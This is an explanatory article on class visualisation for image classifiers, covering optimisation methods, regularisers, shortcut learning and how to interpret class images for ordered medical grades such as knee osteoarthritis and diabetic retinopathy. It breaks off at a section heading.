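# Class visualisation as a check on what image classifiers have learned, and how to read it across ordered grades

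## Image classifiers, graded labels and the idea of a class visualisation

A class visualisation is an artificial image that a computer builds by changing pixels a little at a time until a trained image classifier scores it as highly as possible for one class, such as "banana" or "severe retinopathy". Researchers have made such images since about 2013, mostly to check whether a classifier learned the features its designers had in mind or something incidental that accompanied them. The images can be striking, and it is easy to read too much into them, especially when the classes have an order, as the severity grades of a disease do. A row of these images, one per grade, looks a lot like a time-lapse of the disease.

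### From pixels to class probabilities

An image classifier is a function that takes a grid of numbers and returns a list of probabilities, one for each class. The input numbers give the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel, so a colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 of them. The classifier computes the probabilities through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, transforms it and passes on the result. A training program sets the weights by running labelled examples, often millions of them, through the network and repeatedly adjusting the weights to make the correct class more probable. The weights stay fixed after training.

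The last layer computes a class score for each class, also called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns all the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. For an image *I* with class scores *S*, the class probability of class *c* is

P_c(I) = exp(S_c(I)) / Σ_k exp(S_k(I)),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Suppose a network with three grades gives an image the scores 2 for mild, 1 for moderate and 0 for severe. The class probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now change the image so that "mild" stays at 2 while the other two scores drop to −1 and −2. The probability of "mild" climbs to 0.94, although its class score has not moved at all. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave this as their reason for maximising class scores and leaving class probabilities alone when they made class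 images.

A learned feature is a visual pattern that, as a result of training, activates a unit or combination of units in the network and so shifts one or more class scores. *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), describes the usual progression from edges and corners in the first layer, through shapes and components such as a door or a leaf, to whole buildings or trees in the last few layers. But a single unit can also respond to unrelated things. *Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues, 2017) shows one that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies.

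### How high accuracy can hide a shortcut

Ordinary training lets a network use any pattern that helps to predict the label, including patterns a person would not choose. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing when position no longer predicted the label. It had learned to sort by position, although a person would have sorted by shape. Position here is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about.

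The same thing happens with patients. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays pooled from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new X-rays from the same two systems, it reached an AUC of 0.931. (The AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, already gave an AUC of 0.861. The hospital system is also easy to identify from the image. A network that the researchers trained to do this was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these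 two sources.

The pooled network's AUC fell to 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, where knowing the hospital system doesn't help. On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, it was 0.815. A drop at a new hospital could have many causes. In a more telling follow-up, Zech and colleagues drew new training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, its score at the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. The standard check, accuracy on held-out images from the same source, could not have caught this because those images have the same imbalance.

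Networks can exploit shortcuts in knee X-rays too. Researchers led by Dartmouth Health trained small networks to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an archive that also supplies much of the data for automatic knee grading. Medical Independent (2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The figure for beer is about the same as the pooled pneumonia network's AUC on NIH patients alone. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) still describes shortcuts as an open problem in medical imaging and finds that modern pretrained image encoders do not solve it.

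Some of the shortcuts that image classifiers learn are visible objects. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that stands out on an X-ray, so a classifier for collapsed lungs can end up detecting the tube. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses this as its test case. Class visualisation aims to produce a picture of whatever drives the "collapsed lung" score, in the hope that a radiologist who saw tubing in it would spot the problem at once.

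### Class images, heat maps and galleries of real examples

To make a class visualisation, a researcher freezes the network's weights, starts from a blank or random image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the chosen class's score (the next section describes the procedure). The result is meant to show which visual patterns, among all possible input images, raise the score for the class as a whole, and it does not represent any particular patient or photograph.

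A heat map starts from one given image and marks the regions that influenced the output. Simonyan and colleagues introduced an early version in the same paper as their class images. They computed how much the class score would change with a tiny change to each pixel, and displayed the size of that effect as brightness. A doctor can use a heat map to see which parts of a patient's X-ray influenced the score, but it doesn't show which features the network used there. *Mask of Truth*, a study that blanked out parts of medical images to see which parts networks needed, warns that with eye photographs a heat map may mark the correct region while the network is using the wrong feature inside it.

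The simplest option is to run the classifier over a large collection of real images, sort them by class score and look at the top few. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) describes the difficulties with this method. Someone has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common, and only part of each image may have raised the score, which is hard to tell by looking. If every top-scoring photograph of a dumbbell also has an arm in it, the photographs don't show whether the arm affects the score. An image optimised for a high dumbbell score might show this, since optimisation favours adding an arm only if that raises the score. Olah and colleagues argue more generally that optimisation separates the things that cause a response from things that merely occur alongside them.

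They also say that a collection of real images is more varied and covers the range from weak to strong responses, whereas optimisation generally yields one extreme example. In one of their cases, an optimised image for a unit inside the network showed eyes and downward-curving edges, so a reader might well have concluded that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Further optimised images, which they forced to differ from one another, suggested that it detected fur texture instead. The real images supported this, and one showed a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

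### Where the method came from

Erhan and colleagues had proposed the basic idea in 2009 under the name "activation maximization". They applied it to units inside networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and small patches of natural photographs. They started the search from nine random images and were surprised that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey of the field, traces the method to their 2009 report.

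Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a classifier's outputs. Their network was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Each output corresponded to a named class, so they could pick "goose" or "lemon" and maximise that output. The terminology has been loose ever since, and Olah and colleagues remark that even heat-map methods have sometimes been called "feature visualization".

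In a 2015 Google post, Mordvintsev and colleagues brought class visualisations to a wide public and argued for using them as a check on what a network has learned. They reasoned that a fork needs a handle and two to four tines, while its colour and size don't matter, and that an image of what scores as a fork can help to show whether a network has learned this. Their best-known example is a failure, in which the class images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. In a 2017 article, Olah and colleagues collected and compared the existing techniques, especially the many ways of keeping noise out of the image.

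### Two graded scales

Unlike classes such as dumbbells and forks, severity grades are ordinal, meaning that they have a fixed order but no fixed distance between the steps. Confusing two neighbouring grades is therefore less serious than confusing two distant ones, as El Bellaj, Benradi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*. An ordinary classifier does not account for this order unless its designers train it with a method made for ordered labels. It computes five class scores for five grades just as it would for five kinds of fruit.

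The Kellgren-Lawrence scale grades osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, mostly from X-rays of the knee. Three of its signs need a word of explanation. Osteophytes are bony spurs at the edge of the joint. Joint space is the gap between the bones on the X-ray; cartilage fills it but does not show up, so a narrower gap means lost cartilage. Sclerosis is a hardening of the bone under the cartilage, which makes it look whiter. Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando (2016), in *Classifications in Brief*, reproduce these definitions:

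| Grade | Visible signs in the knee |
|---|---|
| 0 | No narrowing of the joint space, no reactive changes in the bone |
| 1 | Doubtful narrowing, possible small osteophytes |
| 2 | Definite osteophytes, possible narrowing |
| 3 | Moderate osteophytes, definite narrowing, some sclerosis, possible deformity of the bone ends |
| 4 | Large osteophytes, marked narrowing, severe sclerosis, definite deformity of the bone ends |

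The grade definitions are less settled than the table suggests. In 1957 Kellgren and Lawrence published sample X-rays, a list of signs and a one-word description of each grade, but never specified which signs went with which grade. Later researchers did, and Kohn and colleagues report five different descriptions in use. Grade 2, for example, has a slightly narrowed joint space in one version and an unimpaired one in another. Critics also object that the scale assumes a single course for the disease, from osteophytes to narrowing to deformity. Some patients lose cartilage without growing osteophytes, and they don't fit properly into any grade.

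The second scale, the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale, grades the damage diabetes does to the retina, as seen in a photograph of the back of the eye. The signs below come from Cleland (2023), *Comparing the International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy (ICDR) severity scale*, and from the fuller wording in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*.

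| Step | Visible signs in the retina |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No retinopathy |
| 1, mild | Microaneurysms only (tiny bulges in the smallest vessels, visible as red dots) |
| 2, moderate | More than microaneurysms but less than severe: haemorrhages, hard exudates (yellowish deposits from leaking vessels) or cotton wool spots (pale, fluffy patches) |
| 3, severe | Any one of: more than 20 haemorrhages in each of the four quadrants; definite beading of the veins in two or more quadrants; prominent abnormal small vessels within the retina in at least one quadrant. No proliferative signs |
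| 4, proliferative | New vessels growing, or bleeding in front of the retina or into the gel that fills the eye, or both |

The steps on this scale are very uneven. A single haemorrhage can move an eye from mild to moderate, but reaching severe by haemorrhages alone takes more than eighty. Any one of the signs for "severe" is enough for that grade, so two eyes graded severe may have no defining sign in common. Both facts matter for anyone who wants one picture per grade.

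Experts often disagree about neighbouring grades on both scales. For knees, Kohn and colleagues cite studies in which agreement between readers ranged from 0.51 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and a later study that found only 0.38 with the standard front view. *VL-OrdinalFormer* (Ullah and Kim, 2026) names grades 1 and 2 as a particularly hard pair for both readers and networks. The network in *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) recognised only 42% of grade 1 knees, and put 35% of them in grade 0 and 21% in grade 2. A difference of one grade may decide whether a patient gets conservative treatment or an injection into the joint.

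Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, compared two ways of grading retinal images. Three retina specialists discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, and three ophthalmologists graded by majority vote. The two sets of grades differed on 193 of about 1,800 images, by a single step in 157 of those cases. Agreement was lowest for mild disease. Of the 125 images that the specialists settled on as mild, the ophthalmologists' majority had called 38 mild and 67 free of disease. The most common reason for the differences was missed microaneurysms. Another was disagreement over whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a small haemorrhage, which determines whether an otherwise clear eye is graded mild or moderate. The specialists also differed at first on where one grade ended and the next began, and they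 resolved many of their disagreements only after agreeing on tighter definitions than everyday practice uses. Krause and colleagues had consensus grades for only 3,737 of the images they used to develop their network. They used those images for tuning, and trained the network on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades.

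## How an input is optimised for one class

Making a class visualisation resembles training a network, except that the program changes the image and leaves the weights alone. It searches for an image *x* that makes the following number, the objective, as large as possible:

J(x) = S_c(x) − λR(x)

Here S_c(x) is the score for the chosen class *c*, and R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty on images that are too extreme or too noisy. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Simonyan and colleagues used ‖x‖², the sum of the squared pixel values, for R(x).

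### The procedure, worked through with three pixels

The program runs a loop:

1. It starts from random noise or a flat, uniform image.
2. It runs the image through the network and computes the objective (the forward pass).
3. It computes the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels. This is a list with one number per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the objective would rise if that value increased. Backpropagation, the method that training also relies on, yields the whole list in one backward run through the network.
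4. It changes every pixel in proportion to its gradient, x ← x + η∇J(x), where η is the step size.
5. It goes back to step 2 until it meets a stopping rule.

Optimisation usually stops after a fixed number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, stop after 1,000. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, ran 8,192 steps to make class images for tissue seen under a microscope. They report that the process had consistently converged by then.

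A classifier with three pixels and no hidden layers shows what the loop does. Let the class score be w·x with w = (2, −1, 0), and let the penalty be 0.5‖x‖². The gradient of the objective is then w − x. From a zero start with step size 0.1, the first two steps give

x = 0 + 0.1(w − 0) = 0.1w = (0.2, −0.1, 0)

x = 0.1w + 0.1(w − 0.1w) = 0.19w = (0.38, −0.19, 0)

After *t* steps the image is (1 − 0.9^t)w. It has covered 90% of the distance to w after 22 steps and 99% after 44. In the limit it equals w, so the class image is the weight template shown as a picture. It is bright where brightness raises the class score, dark where brightness lowers it, and neutral at the third pixel, which has no effect on the score.

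Without the penalty, the image would be 0.1w, 0.2w, 0.3w and so on, the same pattern with increasing contrast. The penalty also makes noise in the starting image fade, because from a random start x₀, the image after *t* steps is w + 0.9^t(x₀ − w). Without it, the third pixel would keep its random starting value because its gradient is zero, and a reader could easily mistake this leftover noise for something the classifier had learned.

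In a deep network, the gradient depends on the image. Simonyan and colleagues point out that, close to any given image, the class score behaves almost like a linear function whose template is the gradient at that image. Each step follows a template, as in the example, but the template changes from step to step. A dark curve that hardly affects the score on a blank background may raise the score a lot once something like a wheel has formed beside the curve. The optimisation ends at a local maximum, an image whose score no small change can raise. There may be many of these, so the result is one image that the network scores highly rather than a single template for the class.

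The starting image can also leave a trace that has nothing to do with the class. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from each image before training. They started the search from zero and added the average back at the end, so in effect they started from the average photograph. Their images covered 1,000 kinds of object, so that average is presumably close to a featureless blur. But the average of thousands of aligned knee X-rays looks like a knee, so a class image made this way would show a knee even if the classifier had learned nothing about knees.

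### Class score or log probability

The alternative is to maximise the class probability, or more conveniently its logarithm, which has its maximum at the same images. From the softmax formula, log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k), and its gradient is

∇log P_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k

The first term is the class's own score gradient, and the second is the average of all the classes' score gradients, weighted by their current probabilities. For an image with probabilities of 0.67 for mild, 0.24 for moderate and 0.09 for severe, the gradient for "mild" is 0.33∇S_mild − 0.24∇S_moderate − 0.09∇S_severe. The weights on the other classes always add up to the weight on the target class, so lowering the other classes' scores counts for as much as raising the target's. As the target's probability approaches one, all the weights shrink towards zero and the optimisation stalls, even if the target's score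 could still go much higher.

The subtraction removes features that the classes share. Suppose there are two classes, with templates (2, −1, 0) and (2, 1, 0). The first pixel raises both scores equally. Maximising the first class's score gives an image with a bright first pixel, as before. But if both classes start at probability 0.5, the gradient of the first class's log probability is (0, −1, 0), so the first pixel no longer contributes. In general, a score image shows whatever raises the target's score, including features the target shares with other classes, whereas a log-probability image shows what separates the target from those classes. This choice matters a great deal for severity grades, which share most of their features, as a later section explains.

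In practice, nearly everyone maximises the class score rather than the probability. When Simonyan and colleagues tried the probability, the results were "not visually prominent". Gustav and colleagues also got their most recognisable tissue images from the raw class scores. The reason is less settled. The usual explanation is that the optimiser can raise the probability by suppressing rival classes, but Olah and colleagues suggest that the softmax function may be harder to optimise through. They tried a reformulation with the logarithm that should have helped, and found it no better than the raw probability. They add that the problem goes away under a very strong regulariser, such as an image generator, and that maximising the probability can then be principled.

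### Why the plain method produces noise

With little or no regularisation, the loop usually produces an image that scores extremely well but looks like coloured static. Olah and colleagues say carefully tuning the step size doesn't prevent this. Traces of recognisable features may appear after a long run, but the static dominates. The static is high-frequency, meaning that it changes from one pixel to the next, whereas the broad shapes and shading of a photograph are low-frequency.

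Part of the explanation is that an image has so many pixels. Suppose each of the 150,528 pixel values in a colour image had a weight of either 0.01 or -0.01, chosen at random. Changing each value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score would add about 15 to it, and nobody would notice the change. Real networks are vulnerable in much this way. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 30 steps of almost the same procedure on photographs, changing no pixel by more than 1% of the brightness range. This made ResNet50V2, a standard network, classify a ladybird as a monarch butterfly. Inputs altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong are called adversarial examples.

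The structure of the network adds to the noise. Many convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, shrink their intermediate results by max-pooling. This keeps only the largest value in each small block. As the gradient passes back through the network, it goes only to the position that held that value, which leaves a speckled or checkerboard pattern. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Saliency Strikes Back* while studying heat maps, which rely on the same gradient. In ResNet50, the share of high frequencies jumped at every max-pooling step. The same happened in an untrained copy, so this part of the noise does not come from what the network learned. When they replaced max-pooling with averaging, the high frequencies fell clearly. They could also filter the high frequencies out of the gradient and still predict almost as well how the score would respond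 to a small change in the image.

The network responds to some of the static, so not all of it is an artefact of this kind. Every method of removing it therefore rules out some images that score highly, in the hope that the classifier would never be given such images.

### Penalties and blurring

The squared-pixel penalty keeps pixel values from becoming extreme, but does little to reduce static in particular. For example, the pixel rows (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) both have a sum of squares of 4, even though the first changes sign at every step and the second has a single edge.

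Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels instead. It comes to 6 for the flickering row and 2 for the row with one edge. In two dimensions, the usual formula squares each pixel's differences from the pixel below and the pixel to its right, adds the two squares, takes the square root, and sums the results over the image. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) subtracts both penalties, each with its own weight, to visualise features inside a network. Total variation favours large, smooth shapes with clean outlines.

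Penalising total variation also suppresses fine detail. For a flat patch on a plain background, total variation is roughly the contrast times the length of the outline. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has an outline of 40. Twenty-five separate dots of 2 by 2 pixels cover the same area but have a total outline of 200, so at the same contrast their penalty is five times as large. The only sign of mild diabetic retinopathy is tiny red dots. A strong total-variation penalty could remove them from the class image for "mild", or merge them into a blotch, even if the classifier had learned to recognise them.

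Blurring the image a little after every step has a similar effect. Olah and colleagues note that this amounts to a squared penalty on each frequency in the image that grows with frequency, and that it suppresses real edges along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which averages a pixel mainly with neighbours of similar colour, preserves edges somewhat better. Punjabi and Katsaggelos, in *Visualization of Feature Evolution During Convolutional Neural Network Training*, clip pixel values to the normal range and apply a median filter every four steps. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the 5-by-5 block around it, so any lone dot that covers fewer than 13 of the 25 pixels vanishes, whether it is noise or a microaneurysm.

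### Random shifts, rotations and scaling

Another approach optimises the image to score highly even after small random changes. At every step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before the forward pass. Over many steps, it maximises the average score of the altered copies.

Static is lost in this process because it depends on exact alignment. If the template and the image are both (1, −1, 1, −1), the score is 4. Shifting the image by one pixel, with the last value moved to the front, changes the score to −4. The average is 0, so there is nothing to gain from this pattern. If the template and the image are both (1, 1, −1, −1), the score is 4 before the shift and 0 after it, so the average is 2. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse the same idea for heat maps, where the random changes are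 to the pixel values. They show that averaging over such changes is equivalent to smoothing the classifier's output function. The size of the changes determines which features remain, and they prove that heat maps made with two different sizes can contradict each other.

These alterations favour patterns that the classifier recognises despite small changes in position, angle and size, which probably include most features worth knowing about. They make features that depend on precise geometry less likely to appear. In a small X-ray, the gap in a knee joint is only a few pixels wide, and random rescaling changes that width at every step. The class image may still show a narrow gap, but its exact width carries little information.

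### Working with frequencies instead of pixels

The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. Each wave has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). A program can change these waves and compute the pixels from them, instead of changing the pixels directly.

Olah and colleagues do this with a scaling that favours the broad waves. If the program multiplies the stored number for a fine wave by 0.1 before adding it to the image, the gradient for that number is ten times smaller and each change to the number has a ten times smaller effect on the image, so the wave grows a hundred times more slowly. They also recombine the red, green and blue channels into new ones that vary independently in real images. Both techniques change the route of the climb but leave the objective and its maxima the same. Olah and colleagues could not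 tell whether the method just reaches the same maxima faster or ends up at different ones. Either way, the number of steps matters, because the fine waves still grow slowly and a long run might bring out detail that is missing from a short one.

The benefit seems to depend on scaling the waves. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise. But the plain transform only rotates the coordinates, so ordinary gradient ascent on unscaled waves changes the pixels in the same way as ordinary gradient ascent on the pixels, apart from the overall step size. The random shifts, scaling and rotations in their printed algorithm must therefore account for most of the noise suppression.

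With some newer networks, the scaling isn't enough. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) applied the 2017 recipe to all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer (described below). The resulting images had far more energy in the high frequencies than real photographs do. The paper's method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes instead of penalising them. It computes each wave's average magnitude over a large set of photographs once, then adjusts only the phases. This halves the number of values to optimise and makes λ unnecessary. The choice is based on experiments which found that people recognise objects mainly by phase. MACO also adds a little random noise at each step and enlarges a random crop that averages about a quarter of the image.

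Fel and colleagues showed images made from ResNet50V2 to six other classifiers, which recognised the intended class in 82% to 97% of the MACO images and 20% to 64% of those made with the 2017 recipe. They also gave 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and asked which copy the network would score higher. Participants who had seen MACO images for the class did better than those who had seen none, but those who had seen images made with the 2017 recipe did not do significantly better. Making the images more realistic lowered their class score. On one transformer, the noise and crops together lowered it from 11.7 to about 5, so the readable image is far from the one that the network scores highest.

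MACO hides differences in the magnitudes because it fixes them. If one hospital's X-rays are slightly blurrier or grainier than another's, the difference lies mostly in the magnitudes, so a classifier could rely on it heavily and no MACO image would show it. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing spurious features may require images that depart from the natural spectrum. The random crops can also hide a reliance on position. In the example of the network that sorted stars and moons by position, each part of the image would land in different corners of the crop, so the position shortcut would average out. The small shifts of the 2017 recipe would leave it visible.

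All these methods are still in use. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes MACO as probably the latest addition to the family. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 recipe with its random rotation, scaling and cropping. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies random shifts, rotation, scaling and total variation to the compressed images inside an image generator.

In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that hand-designed regularisers leave artefacts and that searching for a single best image is a mistake. The most probable image under a model of natural images need not look like a typical one. For example, if every pixel value were an independent random number around zero, the most probable image would be flat grey, yet practically no random draw would look flat. They prefer to draw many samples with the help of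 an image generator. Generators do give better-looking pictures. *DEXTER* (2025), which uses one, reports 0.94 on an automatic measure of image quality, against 0.37 and 0.82 for two older methods with hand-designed regularisers. But generators also bring in an image prior, which makes it hard to tell what came from the classifier, so a later section covers them separately.

### What differs for vision transformers

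A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, each token can take in information from all the others. One extra token, the class token, does not represent a patch, and the network typically computes the class scores from it after the last layer.

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found a recipe that gave readable images of features inside 38 vision transformers. It combines a total-variation penalty with random shifts, random changes of colour and brightness, and a lot of random noise, and it averages the gradient over several altered copies of the image at each step. Maximising the keys, queries and values, the numbers that control the exchange between patches, gave only static. Maximising numbers in the wider layer that follows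 the exchange, which has 3,072 per patch instead of 768, gave clear images. Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that the network packs too many concepts into the narrower layers for any single number to have a clear meaning.

Ghiasi and colleagues also found that most of a transformer's layers keep the patches' information distinct, but the last layer mixes it. When they applied the final classification step to an ordinary patch's token instead of the class token, accuracy fell only from 84.2% to 75.8% on average, so nearly every token carries a summary of the whole image after the last layer. This may be one reason why transformer class images tend to lack a clear layout. Zhu and Cangelosi describe theirs as more abstract and diffuse than those from three convolutional networks, though with the right colours and textures. Their transformer was also by far the largest of the four networks, so size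 may be part of the cause. When they altered photographs to fool it, the changes formed a grid, which they tentatively attribute to the patches. A regular grid in a transformer's class image is therefore more likely to come from the network's construction than from the class.

In the test by Fel and colleagues, people found the transformer's images harder to use than those of either convolutional network. The transformer's images contain an excess of fine detail, but fine detail in a class image is poor evidence about which details matter in real images. When Ghiasi and colleagues filtered real photographs, they found that transformers depended less on high frequencies than convolutional networks did.

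One workaround is to maximise something other than the class score. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to maximise the six internal units that contributed most to a prediction. Two ResNets gave the resulting image the same class 92% of the time, but a standard vision transformer did so 11% of the time. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, an add-on that re-expresses the network's internal numbers as a longer list of features, most of them zero for any one image. Maximising six of those features raised the transformer's rate to 99% but lowered the ResNets' rates to 80% and 83%. These images show a few features, so the results don't carry over directly to images that maximise a class score. Gustav and colleagues did maximise class scores on a transformer, using a random start and a Fourier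 form, and pathologists could recognise some of the tissues (a later section reports how many).

### Why one starting image is not enough

Because the optimisation stops at a local maximum, the starting image can determine which features appear. Suppose an eye receives a grade if it shows either of two signs, and a classifier has learned this rule correctly. Its score for that grade is the larger of x₁ and x₂, where each number measures how visible one sign is. With the penalty 0.5‖x‖², a start at (0.1, 0) leads to (1, 0) and a start at (0, 0.1) leads to (0, 1), so each class image shows only one sign. Averaging the two images doesn't help, since (0.5, 0.5) scores half as much as either. Any one of three signs is enough for a grade of severe diabetic retinopathy, so a classifier may have learned to recognise beaded veins even if its class image for that grade shows none.

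The simplest way to get varied images is to start from different random inputs, but these may all lead to the same dominant feature. Olah and colleagues describe earlier attempts that started from varied real images, with limited success, and others that grouped the training images of a class by their internal activations and made one image per group. Their own method optimises several images at once and adds a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. The program summarises each image's textures by computing how strongly every pair of feature detectors in a layer responds at the same places, and it lowers the objective when these summaries are similar. For one unit, this produced several kinds of ball, where optimising without the added term had produced a single image.

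The diversity reward can also create meaningless differences. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details such as eyes appear, and the images did not separate the types of ball cleanly, as a person would. So a feature that appears only under the diversity reward needs checking against real images. A feature that recurs across independent random starts is better supported, at least as something that raises the score. Researchers who show only the best-looking of twenty runs discard this information, and they probably also favour images that match their expectations.

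### Settings that a report needs to state

Published recipes for activation maximisation differ so much that a reader learns very little from the name alone. The table compares three recipes. The last, *Feature Visualization by Optimization*, is a short public code notebook for a tiny classifier of 32-pixel images.

| Setting | *Feature Visualization* | Fel and colleagues (MACO) | *Feature Visualization by Optimization* |
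|---|---|---|---|
| What the program changes | Scaled Fourier waves, recombined colours | Phases only | Pixels, kept in range by a squashing function |
| Update rule and step size | Adam, 0.05 | NAdam, 1.0 | Adam, 0.25 |
| Steps | 2,560 | 256 | 20,000 |
| Measures against noise | Shifts of up to 16 and then 8 pixels, scaling by up to 5%, rotation by up to 5 degrees | Fixed magnitudes, noise of up to 0.1, random crops | Bilateral filter over 3 by 3 pixels |

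(Adam and NAdam are update rules that adapt the step size for each value separately.)

The set of classes a network is trained on also affects its class images. Punjabi and Katsaggelos trained a network on four classes (tree frogs, flamingos, pool tables and hamburgers), and it reached 93% accuracy. Its class images were simple, such as green lines for the frog and pink shapes for the flamingo. The same type of network trained on 1,000 classes produced images with frog eyes, flamingo necks and hamburger buns. A network apparently learns only as much detail as it needs to separate its classes. A classifier with five severity grades may therefore produce much plainer images than the famous ones from 1,000-class networks, even if nothing is wrong with it.

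For someone else to reproduce a class image, the report has to give:

- the network, its classes and the exact set of trained weights (Gustav and colleagues, for example, trained five versions for cross-validation and made their images from one);
- the objective, meaning the class score, the log probability or something else;
- the starting image, the random seeds, the number of runs and how the authors chose which ones to show;
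- the form of the image (pixels, scaled waves or phases only) and, for MACO, the set of photographs behind the fixed magnitudes;
- every penalty with its weight, every filter, and every random alteration with its range and its place in the order;
- the update rule, the step size and the number of steps;
- the image size, the scaling of the pixel values before they enter the network, and anything done for display, such as adding an average image or stretching the contrast;
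- the final class score and class probability, together with the scores that real images of the class receive.

Authors often leave out the last two. If a program stretches each image to full contrast, faint and strong patterns look alike. A final score is also hard to interpret on its own. In the notebook, it was 69 for "truck" and 210 for "deer", although all ten classes used the same settings.

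## What a coherent or an incoherent image indicates

Even a fully documented class image is only a piece of evidence about what the network learned. How far it should change a reader's mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of such an image if the network had learned the intended feature, divided by its probability if the network had not. Multiplying the reader's earlier odds that the network learned the feature by this ratio gives the new odds.

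Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a knee classifier has learned to recognise a narrowed joint space. Suppose also that the class image for grade 4 would show a narrow gap 60% of the time if the classifier had learned this, and 10% of the time if it had not, since the gap could come from the starting image or a reader may imagine one. An image with a narrow gap then has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability from 50% to 86%. An image without one has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and lowers the probability from 50% to 31%.

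Many recipes rarely give readable images. If a recipe showed a gap 10% of the time when the network had learned that feature and 2% of the time when it hadn't, seeing the gap would still be good evidence that the network had learned it, with a likelihood ratio of 5. Not seeing the gap would have a ratio of 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, and would lower the probability only from 50% to 48%. A reader therefore needs to know how often the same recipe gives coherent images when a network has learned the feature before treating an incoherent image as evidence that it hasn't.

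### What a coherent image supports

A recognisable structure in a class image is there because it raised the class score, unless it came from the starting image, the regulariser or the reader's imagination. The standard example is Google's dumbbell images, in which muscular arms appeared with the dumbbells. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and required only that the image have statistics like those of natural photographs, such as correlated neighbouring pixels. That constraint favours smooth patches but can't produce an arm, so arms would have been very unlikely to appear if they had not raised the "dumbbell" score. Nobody was hoping to find arms, and an unexpected structure is often better evidence than an expected one, because readers who look for a narrowed joint space may well find one in a vague dark band.

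The dumbbell images don't show how much the network relied on arms when it classified real photographs, and the post reports no test of this. The network might still have recognised a dumbbell lying on a gym floor with no arm in view. One test would be to compare its scores for photographs of the same dumbbells with and without a hand holding them, and for photographs of bare arms with no dumbbell. The suggested cause, that the network had perhaps never been given a dumbbell without an arm, is even easier to check by looking through the training photographs. The class images were useful mainly because they suggested these tests, which few people would have thought of otherwise.

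The same gap exists when the image shows a structure the designers wanted. A class image is very different from any real photograph, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) found that such images activate much of a standard network differently from real images of the same class. So a pattern that raises the score in the class image may have little effect on the score for a real patient's image. Other patterns may raise the score just as much, since one run finds only one local maximum. The network may also respond to the right structure in the wrong circumstances. In a knee X-ray, the angle of the beam can make the gap between the bones look narrow, and a class image with a convincing narrow gap doesn't show whether the classifier allows for that.

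### Why an image can be incoherent

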